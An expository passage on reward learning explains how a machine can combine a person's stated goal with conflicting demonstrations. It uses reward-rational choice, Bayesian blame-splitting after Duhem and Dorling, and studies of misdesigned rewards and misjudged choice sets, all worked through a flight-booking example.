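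This limit is less serious when preferences generalise from one outcome to others. The basic theorem assumes that the machine can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Lavaland is at the opposite extreme, since a single weight covers every lava cell. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to preferences that are the same within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the amount of information required would probably still be prohibitive. They suggest that the machine should keep updating its reward as it interacts with the designer and the environment. On that view, what a person does after stating her goal is valuable even when it contradicts what she said, because it can supply information missing from the original statement.

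## One model for goals and demonstrations: reward-rational choice

A machine with a stated goal and a demonstration that conflicts with it needs a common way to compare them. For each candidate reward, inverse reward design gives the probability of a written goal, and inverse reinforcement learning gives the probability of a person's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues showed that both are cases of one formula, which also covers sentences, physical corrections and switching the machine off. In every case the person picks one of several options, and she is more likely to pick an option if it leads to better behaviour. They call this *reward-rational choice*, and often add "implicit" because in most cases nobody lists the options.

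### Every signal as a choice

A reward scores behaviour, so it can't directly score a sentence or the press of a switch. The *grounding function*, written ψ, translates each option into what the machine would do. With the choice set C and the rationality coefficient β, it gives the probability of any signal c:

P(c | R, C) = exp(β · E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[R(ψ(c′))]), summing over every option c′ in C

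The E stands for an average, because some options correspond to a range of behaviours. To apply the formula to a new kind of signal, a researcher has to say what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the machine. Jeon and colleagues did this for nine kinds of signal from earlier research, including these five:

| Signal | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
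| Written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the machine would do in the training environment if it pursued that reward |
| Sentence | Every instruction the person could have given | An equal mix of all the behaviours that fit the instruction |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
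| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |

When Alice books a flight, her choice set is the four flights on sale, and each option stands for itself. When she writes a reward, the formula is the one from inverse reward design. When she gives an instruction in words, it stands for all the flights that fit it, and its score is their average. "Nothing longer than five hours" fits three of the four flights. Under the weights she stated, −1 for each dollar and −9 for each hour, those three average about −30, while "the shortest" scores −18. At β = 0.1, someone with those weights would be about three times as likely to say "the shortest" as to give the looser instruction. If Alice gives the looser one, the assistant has some evidence that she is in less of a hurry than those weights imply.

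As with the red apples, the assistant learns from what she could have said instead. Jeon and colleagues point out that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

Some signals, such as reward and punishment, fit the model less neatly. People reward or punish a machine for doing better or worse than they expected, so a punishment has to stand for the behaviour they expected, which the machine may never have observed. Jeon and colleagues had to modify several of the original methods slightly, and they do not claim that every kind of feedback fits. They also warn that a machine can be wrong about a choice set it never sees. This problem comes up again when a contradiction might have several causes.

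### Multiplying the signals

For several signals, the machine multiplies their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = P(c₁ | R, C₁) · … · P(cₙ | R, Cₙ)

Each signal has its own choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient. Bayes' rule turns the product of the signals' likelihoods into a posterior over rewards, as it does for a single choice.

The product is correct if the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true reward is fixed, knowing one signal would not help predict another. Alice's words and her bookings can still be related, because both depend on what she wants, but nothing else may connect them. If both reflect the same mistake, as with the forgotten baggage fees, the formula will count it twice.

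Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, avoid this assumption for a driver who nudges the steering wheel while speaking. They multiply the probability of the nudge by the probability of the words *given the nudge*. A language model is given the words and the change in the car's path, and estimates which features the driver means, how far their weights should move, and how confident it is. The higher its confidence, the more the learned weights follow the words rather than the nudge. "Stay away!" next to a cone and a puddle produces a cautious change to both weights, while "Stay away from the cones" produces a large change to the cone weight alone. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining the two by simpler rules.

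In these examples, the words explain the correction. Alice's words conflict with her bookings, so her case is a harder test of the product.

### Four flights and three candidate rewards

Suppose the assistant considers three rewards that are initially equally likely. The first is the one Alice stated, which subtracts 1 point for each dollar and 9 for each hour. The second subtracts 9 points for each dollar and 1 for each hour, as her bookings suggest. The third subtracts 5 points for each dollar and each hour. The assistant scores each flight under each reward, then uses β = 0.1 to calculate how likely Alice would be to choose the most expensive flight or the cheapest.

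| Candidate weights (dollar, hour) | 9 hours, $1 | 5 hours, $2 | 2 hours, $6 | 1 hour, $9 | Chance of choosing the $9 flight | Chance of choosing the $1 flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-minded (1, 9) | −82 | −47 | −24 | −18 | 62.3% | 0.10% |
| Middle (5, 5) | −50 | −35 | −40 | −50 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Cost-minded (9, 1) | −18 | −23 | −56 | −82 | 0.10% | 61.3% |

For example, the middle reward gives the $9 flight a score of −50, and exp(0.1 × −50) is 0.0067. The same terms for all four flights add up to 0.0620. Dividing the $9 flight's term by this total gives 10.9%.

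The assistant treats "the shortest" as a single choice of the $9 flight, as if Alice had picked from four instructions that each selected one flight. The priors are equal, so the posterior is proportional to the column for the $9 flight. The time-minded reward gets 85%, the middle one 15% and the cost-minded one 0.1%.

Then Alice books the $1 flight. The assistant multiplies the two chances for each candidate:

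- Time-minded: 0.623 × 0.00103 = 0.00064
- Middle: 0.109 × 0.109 = 0.0118
- Cost-minded: 0.00102 × 0.613 = 0.00062

These add up to 0.0131, so the middle reward has a probability of 0.0118 / 0.0131, or about 0.90. Each further booking of the $1 flight multiplies each reward's product by its entry in the last column of the table again.

| Evidence | Time-minded | Middle | Cost-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
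| Stated goal only | 85% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Goal and one $1 booking | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Goal and two | 0.04% | 77% | 23% |
| Goal and three | practically 0 | 37% | 63% |
| Goal and four | practically 0 | 10% | 90% |

After one contrary booking, the assistant is 90% sure of the middle reward, whose best flight is the five-hour one for $2. Alice neither asked for that flight nor booked it. Under either extreme reward, one of her two choices is a 64-point mistake, while under the middle reward both are 15-point mistakes. The Boltzmann model makes two moderate mistakes much more likely than one very large one. By the third booking, Alice has made four moderate mistakes under the middle reward but still only one large one under the cost-minded reward, so the cost-minded reward becomes the most likely.

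The totals over the choice set account for all of the middle reward's advantage. Together, the two flights Alice chose cost $10 and take ten hours, which adds up to −100 points under every candidate. The candidates differ only in how they score the other options. A time-minded traveller who books the nine-hour flight passes up one that scores −18, but the best flight available to the middle traveller scores only −35. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of this calculation for demonstrations that leaves out these totals, so it would leave all three candidates tied on Alice's two choices.

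The 90% figure is also only a comparison among three candidates. If the assistant had not included the middle one, the other two would be almost exactly even. The middle reward doesn't explain the evidence well either. It predicts this pair of choices 1.2% of the time, while picking flights at random would produce them one time in sixteen, or 6%. If Alice exaggerated her hurry and then economised too much, a compromise is reasonable. If she meant one signal and the other was an error, multiplying the likelihoods has produced a confident answer that is probably wrong. This weakness led Krasheninnikov and colleagues to look for an alternative.

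The result also depends on using the same β for both signals. Suppose Alice is careless with instructions, so the assistant uses 0.01 for her statement and keeps 0.1 for her bookings. One booking of the $1 flight is then enough to give the cost-minded reward a probability of 80%. If she is careful with instructions but careless when she books, swapping the two values gives the time-minded reward 80%. The same evidence leads to opposite conclusions depending on which source the assistant believes is more reliable, and the assistant can't learn that from one statement and one booking.

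*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for measuring β separately for each kind of feedback instead of using a default. In simulations and a study with real people, overestimating people's rationality made the learned rewards much worse. Fitting β to data helped even when people's errors were systematic and did not follow the Boltzmann model. To do this for Alice, the assistant would need a few cases where it already knew what she wanted, so that it could check how often her words and her bookings each matched it.

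### A weighted average of behaviour

With a continuous range of weights instead of three candidates, the product has a simple general form. As the previous section explained, a stated goal counts approximately as β imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour it leads to. Let φ̃ be the feature counts of that behaviour, and suppose the person also gives n real demonstrations with average feature counts φ_D. If the demonstrations come from the same environment, and their own rationality coefficient is 1, multiplying the likelihoods gives:

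P(w | goal, demonstrations) ∝ P(w) · exp(w · (β φ̃ + n φ_D)) / Z(w)^(β + n)

This is what the machine would have calculated from β + n ordinary demonstrations with average feature counts

φ̄ = (β φ̃ + n φ_D) / (β + n)

When the prior is flat, the best-fitting weights are those at which the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. For rewards that are weighted sums, this slope is (β + n) times the difference between φ̄ and the feature counts that the model predicts for a person with weights w. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works through the general version of this step. The slope is zero when the predicted counts equal φ̄, so under the best-fitting reward, a person would on average accumulate the weighted average of the two sources' feature counts. This result follows from substituting the approximation in *Inverse Reward Design* into Jeon and colleagues'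 product formula. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove a related theorem about their own method, in which the feature counts of every learned reward lie between those of two input rewards.

For example, if Alice's goal counts as one imaginary booking of the $9 flight and she then books the five-hour flight for $2, the averages are $5.50 and three hours. The weights that reproduce these averages subtract about 0.18 points per dollar and 0.35 per hour, so an hour is worth about $2 to her. With those weights, she would most often choose the two-hour flight for $6, on 36% of trips. Again, the compromise favors a flight that matches neither her stated goal nor her booking. If the assistant thought Alice was better at stating goals, it would count her statement as more imaginary bookings, and the averages would move towards $9 and one hour.

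The model averages behaviour, which can give strange results when the two sources are far apart. If Alice books the nine-hour flight for $1 instead, the averages are $5 and five hours, which add up to 10. The two flights she chose also add up to 10 each, but the others add up to 7 and 8. She could therefore average $5 and five hours only by alternating between the most expensive flight and the slowest and never taking the ones in between. No finite weights predict exactly that. The fit keeps improving as the weights more strongly reward both spending money and spending time on planes, because the two flights she chose have the highest totals. The assistant needs a prior that rules out such rewards, as the list of three candidates did.

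The single average also depends on the shared environment. If Alice stated her goal with the old two-flight route in mind, the statement and the bookings have different totals. The best-fitting reward then has to balance two gaps. The first is between the behaviour her goal leads to on the old route and the behaviour the model predicts there. The second is between her bookings on the new route and the model's prediction for that route. Multiplied by β and n respectively, the two gaps must cancel out. They can both be zero, in which case one reward reproduces both sources and the apparent conflict disappears.

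### A robot arm with agreeing signals

Jeon and colleagues show how signals combine using the example of a robot arm that has to balance efficient movement against its distances from a person and a table. They simplify the formula by making β infinite, so the person never makes a mistake and each signal rules out every reward that disagrees with it. They start with 1,371 possible settings of the three weights.

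The designer first writes a reward with equal weights, which produces the right movements in two training environments. Many other combinations of weights do too, but in two new environments some of them would bring the arm too close to the person or the table. Then the robot proposes an inefficient path that stays too close to the table, and the designer improves it, which rules out rewards that give up too much efficiency to stay near the table. Finally, the robot shows two paths and asks which is better, and the designer chooses the one that puts efficiency ahead of distance from the table. All the remaining combinations produce the right movements in all four environments.

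The three signals narrow the answer and never contradict each other, because they all come from the same true weights and the written reward is right in the training environments. The case study therefore shows how a designer can complete a goal by adding other feedback, but it doesn't test what to do if the feedback shows that the goal was wrong. The simplified formula couldn't handle that case, because it assumes Alice always chooses perfectly, and no value of an hour makes both the $9 flight and the $1 flight the best choice.

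### Choosing to show instead of tell

So far, the assistant has learned from what Alice said and what she booked. It could also learn from the fact that she booked a flight herself after telling the assistant what to do. Jeon and colleagues call this decision about how to communicate a *meta-choice*. They model it with the same formula:

P(type i | R) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ), summing over every available type j

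Here Vᵢ is the average reward the person can expect from giving feedback of type i, allowing for the mistakes she might make. A new coefficient, β₀, describes how well she chooses between types. The machine multiplies the probability of the type by the probability of the particular signal within that type.

Suppose the assistant is about to book the $9 flight, as Alice asked. She can let it go ahead, or take over and book a flight herself. Under the time-minded reward, letting it go ahead scores −18, while taking over scores about −21 on average, because at β = 0.1 she sometimes books badly. With β₀ also at 0.1, she would take over 42% of the time under that reward, 74% under the middle reward and almost 100% under the cost-minded one. So if she takes over, the probability of her stated goal drops from 85% to 76% before she has even picked a flight. If she then books the $1 flight, the probability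 of the cost-minded reward is about 6.5%, compared with 4.8% when the assistant ignores the meta-choice.

That change is small, but it can be much larger when one type of feedback is clearly unsuitable. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava on it. The person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction went through lava, so it was better to switch the robot off. A robot that considered the rejected corrections became more certain that lava was bad than one that learned only from the off signal. In another layout, correcting the path was better, and the robot could infer from not being switched off that reaching the goal was important. The robots that used this information lost less reward in new environments, and their advantage grew with β₀.

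The inference can also mislead the robot. In another test, averaged over 50 reward functions, the simulated person chose between types of feedback at random, but the robot assumed there was a reason for each choice. Its beliefs were far from what they should have been, and it lost considerably more reward. When the person chose with at least moderate care, a wrong value of β₀ had little effect on the robot's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that each choice has a reason for people who seem poor at choosing between types.

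The assumption also makes sense only when the person is trying to communicate. When Alice booked flights before she had an assistant, she wasn't choosing to demonstrate her preferences instead of stating them. If she watches the assistant follow her instruction and then overrules it, she is responding to the result of pursuing the stated goal, so her booking is more direct evidence against that goal than an earlier booking of the same flight.

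### Experiments with several kinds of feedback

Most experiments on combining feedback test whether different kinds complement each other. On simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were more useful at first, while comparisons, in which a person says which of two behaviours is better, were better for refining the answer later. Bıyık and colleagues also recommend that order for robots and prove that it is the most informative. They mention earlier research suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. A car that learned only from its owner's driving would get this wrong, but asking her to compare two ways of driving could correct it.

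*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the order. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one implies that the person rejected many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two behaviours, including ones nobody would demonstrate. Even unlimited feedback from one environment left some ambiguity, and a method that chose informative environments first did better in new ones. So if a goal and a demonstration conflict, another example from the same situation may be less useful than one from a different situation.

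The product formula is often hard to compute because it treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) note in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that in most practical problems a machine can't sum over all of them. Their method, LEOPARD, compares a demonstration only with behaviour the machine has observed, including its own, and learns to rank the demonstration higher. It can also use failed demonstrations, which it ranks lower. LEOPARD did better than standard methods when feedback was limited, and combining types of feedback often helped.

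The error that LEOPARD minimises can also help to spot conflicts. Brown and colleagues prove that if this error is below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every ranking LEOPARD has received. If one ranking puts the $1 flight above the $9 flight and another puts it below, no reward can agree with both, so the error cannot fall below log 2. A high error does not always mean there is a conflict, because the error can also be high when the machine has not finished learning.

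Learning a separate reward from each type of feedback and averaging them is easier than multiplying likelihoods, but less reliable. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback in ten environments. In a task where a two-legged "cheetah" learns to run, averaging the six learned rewards worked as well as using the best single type. In a walking task, averaging did no better than using a typical single type, and sometimes did worse. Averaging can fail, for example, when separately learned rewards have different scales and one dominates the average.

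In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) returned to multiplying together a separate likelihood for each type of feedback. They trained a neural network to find one reward that explains demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals together. Using all four gave the best or nearly the best performance in four of six environments. On a grid with a cliff, where 100 represents near-optimal behaviour, the joint method scored 100 and averaging separate rewards scored 55. Some of the benefit came from having more feedback in total. When they held the total amount fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the continuous control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative type was often better.

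They also tested the effect of misjudging how reliable the feedback is. On two of the grids, when the machine misjudged the reliability of the comparisons, ratings or stop signals, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance because the other types of feedback compensated. When the machine underestimated how noisy the demonstrations were, performance fell to between 38% and 50% of its original level. Each grid had only one demonstration, against 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, so a large amount of other feedback does not necessarily protect a machine that trusts a bad demonstration too much.

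Baur and colleagues, Metz and colleagues, and Brown and colleagues all generated their feedback from a known true reward. The simulated people made errors, but they never stated a wrong goal and then behaved in a way that showed it was wrong. A machine that faces such a person has to decide whether the goal, the demonstration or its model of the person is at fault, and a good average score on these benchmarks does not indicate which.

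## What a contradiction refutes: the goal, the demonstrator or the model

When Alice asks for the shortest flight and then books the nine-hour one for $1, her assistant finds a contradiction only because it is making several assumptions. It assumes that her statement describes what she wants, and that she was trying to book the flight she wanted and could do so. It also assumes that its model is right about which flights she could see, how long they take and what she cares about. If all of this is true and β is 0.1, she would book the nine-hour flight about one time in a thousand. When she does book it, at least one assumption is probably false, but the booking doesn't show which.

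Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the early twentieth-century French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything, she also needs assumptions about her instruments and everything else that could affect the result. If the prediction fails, she learns that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (Duhem, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

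The encyclopedia gives two similar cases with different outcomes. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Calculations by Adams and Leverrier then led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. This time the strategy failed, and nobody could explain the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

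Duhem thought scientists had to rely on good sense to decide what to give up. As the philosopher Milena Ivanova summarises his view, no rule can tell them when to be radical and when to be conservative. Duhem's answer is little help to an engineer, who can't program good sense into a booking assistant without specifying what it consists of.

### Dividing the blame

The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed in 1979 using Bayes' rule to divide the blame. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, simplified the calculation and reapplied it to his original example. Astronomers had observed that the moon's motion was speeding up. Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, until Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The theory then conflicted with the observation, unless something such as tidal friction was changing the earth's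 rotation. Astronomers had thought it plausible that such influences were too small to matter, but they gave up that assumption and kept Newton's theory.

Let T be the theory, H the assumption that other influences are small, and E the observation. Bayes' rule gives:

P(T | E) / P(not T | E) = [P(T) / P(not T)] · [P(E | T) / P(E | not T)]

where P(E | T) = P(E | T, H) · P(H) + P(E | T, not H) · P(not H), and similarly for "not T".

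Dorling estimated that a typical astronomer would have given T a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6. E is impossible if both are true. If H is false, E is equally probable whether or not T is true, and this probability can be set to 1 because only ratios matter. If H is true and T is false, E is only 1/50 as probable, because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory explained the moon's motion just as poorly. These values make P(E | T) 0.4 and P(E | not T) 0.412. The probability of Newton's theory therefore falls only from 90% to 89.7%, while the probability of H falls from 60% to 0.3%.

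The observation counts mainly against H even when H starts out more probable than T. Dorling checked this by swapping the two starting probabilities. With T at 0.6 and H at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while H falls to 0.067. H falls further because giving it up explains the observation, whereas giving up Newton's theory generally doesn't. Dorling contrasts this with the social sciences, where a plausible rival theory usually predicts the awkward result, so the original theory's probability falls much more.

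Alice's case is closer to the social sciences, because many goals other than "the shortest" would explain a cheap booking. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that her stated goal is wrong. She always deviates from the goal if it is wrong, but even if it is right she deviates 10% of the time, either because she makes a mistake or because the assistant's model is wrong. The assistant assumes such errors are equally common whether or not the goal is right.

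| What is wrong | Probability before the booking | Chance of a deviation | Probability after a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| The goal only | 18% | 100% | 64% |
| Alice or the model only | 8% | 100% | 29% |
| The goal, and Alice or the model | 2% | 100% | 7% |

One deviation raises the probability that the goal is wrong from 0.2 to 0.71. The goal is the most likely source of the conflict because, before the deviation, it was twice as likely to be wrong as everything else combined, and because the rival goals explain the booking.

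A different booking can leave the probability that Alice's goal is wrong almost unchanged. Suppose the website also offers a six-hour flight for $8, and Alice books that. The two-hour flight for $6 is both cheaper and faster, so the six-hour flight can't be her best choice however she trades off money and time. Assume she is 50 times as likely to book it if she has made a mistake or the assistant has misunderstood her as she is if she is careful and has some other goal. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that her goal is wrong rises only from 20% to 23%, while the probability that she made a mistake or the model is wrong rises from 10% to 97%. The model might, for example, leave out a free meal on the six-hour flight.

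Not everyone accepts this solution. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, called it "Dorling's Homework Problem", a name that Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, describes as somewhat pejorative. One worry is that anyone free to choose the starting probabilities can also choose what to blame. Dorling had to guess how nineteenth-century scientists would have bet, although he found that his conclusion survived large changes in those guesses. Someone building a machine is in a better position, because experiments can measure some of the error rates.

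### Why repetition stops helping

If Alice's slips are independent, a second deviation is strong evidence that the goal is wrong. Two in a row would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the goal were correct, so the probability that it is wrong rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 0.96.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that Alice has a standing bias, meaning a habit or false belief that makes her deviate on every trip. For example, she may have misread the timetable. If she has no such bias, she slips on about 5.3% of trips, which keeps the overall chance of a deviation on a single trip at 10%.

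| Deviations in a row | Goal wrong, if all errors are independent slips | Goal wrong, if half are a standing bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 96% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 83% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 83% |

More repetitions make a run of slips less and less plausible, but they have no effect on the comparison between a wrong goal and a standing bias, because both predict a deviation every time. Before any bookings, the probability of a wrong goal was 0.2, and the probability of a right goal with a biased Alice was 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. The ratio between them is five to one, and it stays five to one however often she books the cheap flight. Once slips are out of the question, the probability that the goal is wrong is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, if w is the prior probability that the goal is wrong and b is the chance of a standing fault, the limit is:

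w / (w + (1 − w) · b)

An assistant that treats every deviation as an independent slip will become far too confident that the goal is wrong after a handful of bookings, because a standing bias could cause the same deviation each time. To distinguish a wrong goal from a standing bias, the assistant needs observations for which the two make different predictions.

When several people want the same thing, another demonstrator can provide such evidence. Two engineers who teach the same robot to load a dishwasher are unlikely to have the same bad habits. But the robot's camera may be miscalibrated for both of them, so changing the demonstrator may not remove a fault in the robot's model. If two of the five percentage points of standing error come from the model, no number of engineers with independent habits can raise the probability that the goal is wrong above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), or 0.93.

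### How often people write the wrong goal

The starting probability of 0.2 was invented for the example, but two studies suggest how often hand-written rewards are wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (first version 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and could estimate the scores of whole drives for nine of them. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

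They then tested how much risk each reward would accept. For every reward there is some chance of success p at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for the whole drive. For example, if staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores 100 and a crash scores −50, then p is 1/3. The reward would favour driving even if the car crashed on nearly two trips out of three. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate that legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

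These rewards fail partly because many of them mix what the designers wanted with hints about how to achieve it. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A reward that penalises lane changes gives a low score to a demonstration in which a human driver changes lanes to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian, and the fault is clearly in the reward. But a reward that is wrong about crashes may be right in the situation where a demonstration contradicts it, especially if its designers tuned it by testing that situation.

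Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how often people get a simple reward wrong. They recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. The task was to keep a simulated creature fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The creature moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It became thirsty at random and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

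When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' final rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the corners were opposite. So 53% of these trained people failed to write four numbers that worked in every layout, although they knew what the creature was supposed to achieve.

Most participants made the mistake of rating how good each condition was, forgetting that the machine adds up the rewards over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the machine could earn the most points by staying at the water and drinking forever.

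Both failure rates can serve as starting probabilities in the earlier calculation. If a demonstrator deviates from a correct goal 10% of the time, then in the easy layout one deviation makes the goal 67% likely to be wrong, and in the hard layout 92% likely. A machine should therefore adjust its starting probability to the situation instead of using one figure per person. These numbers come from one artificial task and one-hour sessions, so they are only a rough guide to other tasks.

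Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a version of the same task to study people choosing a reward to match someone else's preferences. In one condition, participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with that person's ranking of behaviours. In August 2026, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* still listed reward hacking and misalignment with people's preferences among the recurring failures of reward design. The earlier error rates are for people writing numbers by hand, so they may not apply to the many rewards that language models now write, and they are an even weaker guide to a sentence like Alice's.

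### When the machine has the wrong list of options

A machine can know a person's goal and how reliably she chooses, and still misinterpret her because it is wrong about her options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

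The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose the website shows her only two flights, the nine-hour one for $1 and a ten-hour one that also costs $1. She is in a hurry, so she books the nine-hour flight. Her assistant assumes she was choosing from the usual four flights. With the three candidate rewards from the previous section and β at 0.1, it lowers the probability that she wants what she stated from 85% to 5%. If it had known she saw only two flights, it would have raised that probability slightly, to 87%, because she booked the shorter one.

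Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind on simulated grids with lava. In each test, a simulated person chose the best path from her own list, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. They measured the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her list, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Error in the robot's list | Average reward lost |
|---|---|
| Too short, but includes the best path, which the person could also choose | 0.04 |
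| Too long, and the person could also choose the best path | −0.04 |
| Partly overlaps with hers, and both include the best path | −0.001 |
| Too long, and includes a best path that she couldn't choose | 0.228 |
| Partly overlaps with hers, and includes a best path that she couldn't choose | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because most mistakes about the list did not change what the robot did. When the lists partly overlapped and the person's list lacked the best path, the average was much higher because of a few very large losses, the largest of them 24.7. In such a case, the best path on the person's list can be the worst on the robot's. One simulated person had only bad paths available and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that path and several shorter ones with less lava, so it concluded that she wanted a long path with a lot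 of lava. The same happens with Alice's two-flight website, where the best flight on her list is the slowest on the assistant's.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options rather than a short one, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. Some errors are also easy to detect. If Alice books a flight that isn't on the assistant's list, that shows the list is wrong. The researchers say the robot should then fall back on a safe default. But if her choice is on both the assistant's list and the one she saw, nothing about it looks unusual. And if the website always hides the same flights, more bookings won't expose the error.

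These experiments used randomly generated lists, so they do not show how common each error is in practice. The researchers also tested one realistic bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. This bias alone made the robot learn a badly wrong reward, with a loss of 0.666.

### Demonstrating in order to teach

Demonstrators' error rate is harder to measure, because it depends on the task and the researcher has to know what the demonstrator wanted. Demonstrators also deviate from a correct goal on purpose. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else what the task was.

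In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Those who were showing the task took a route that made their goal obvious early. They entered the goal from the more informative side on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task. In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others deducted points. Participants who were doing the task took efficient routes to the end, while those who were showing it wandered across several colours of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes went in loops.

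The demonstrators who made those loops were competent and wanted to finish, but they took longer because they were also showing which tiles were safe. If the stated goal were to finish quickly, the loops would seem to conflict with it. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method still learned the tiles' rewards better from these demonstrations than from those of people who were just doing the task, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

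The researchers model a teacher as someone who chooses a demonstration according to how strongly it would convince an observer:

P(demonstration | R, showing) ∝ P(R | demonstration)^α

P(R | demonstration) is the probability that an observer would assign to the true reward R after seeing the demonstration, if the observer assumed that the demonstrator was just doing the task. A larger α means a more careful teacher.

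Alice's $1 booking can be interpreted in the same way. If it was an ordinary booking, the assistant gives the cost-minded reward a probability of about 5%, as in the previous section, and favours the compromise. If she booked it to teach the assistant what she wants, and α is 3, that probability rises to 39%, because a careful teacher with middling preferences would very rarely choose such an extreme example. At α = 1, teaching makes almost no difference. So the assistant needs to know whether Alice was teaching it, and how carefully, to decide how much her booking counts against her stated goal.

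### Signs that separate the suspects

Consistency is the easiest sign to check. If Alice books the cheapest flight on every route, her choices are probably not slips, but the goal could still be wrong, she could have a persistent bias, or the assistant could be wrong about which options she had. Observing her in different circumstances does more to separate these explanations than observing her again in the same ones. If she stops booking the cheapest flights when she uses a different website, the first website probably hid the faster flights or displayed them badly.

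How much worse off the deviation leaves Alice also matters, because the Boltzmann model makes mistakes with serious consequences much rarer than minor ones. If she sits through a nine-hour flight and then books another, she is also less likely to have misread the timetable, because she has now experienced the result. A practice booking that she will never have to fly on doesn't give her that experience. Serious consequences don't rule out every bias, though, since people can repeat harmful habits for years.

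The assistant can also look at what the deviations have in common. If each slip were equally likely to favour a lower price, a better departure time or a preferred airline, there would be only a 1 in 243 chance that five slips all favoured a lower price. If all five do, the most likely explanations are that the goal gives price too little weight or that Alice has a bias about prices. Deviations that share no feature fit carelessness better, but they could also mean she cares about something the assistant doesn't measure.

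Finally, the assistant should ask whether Alice had this kind of situation in mind when she stated her goal. If she was looking at these four flights, a cheap booking is more likely to be a mistake or a misunderstanding than if she was thinking of the old route. If she has changed her mind since, the goal is out of date, however carefully she thought about it at the time.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

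Each of these signs depends on an assumption about people's mistakes, for example that large ones are rarer than small ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without any such assumption, behaviour can't narrow down a person's goals at all.

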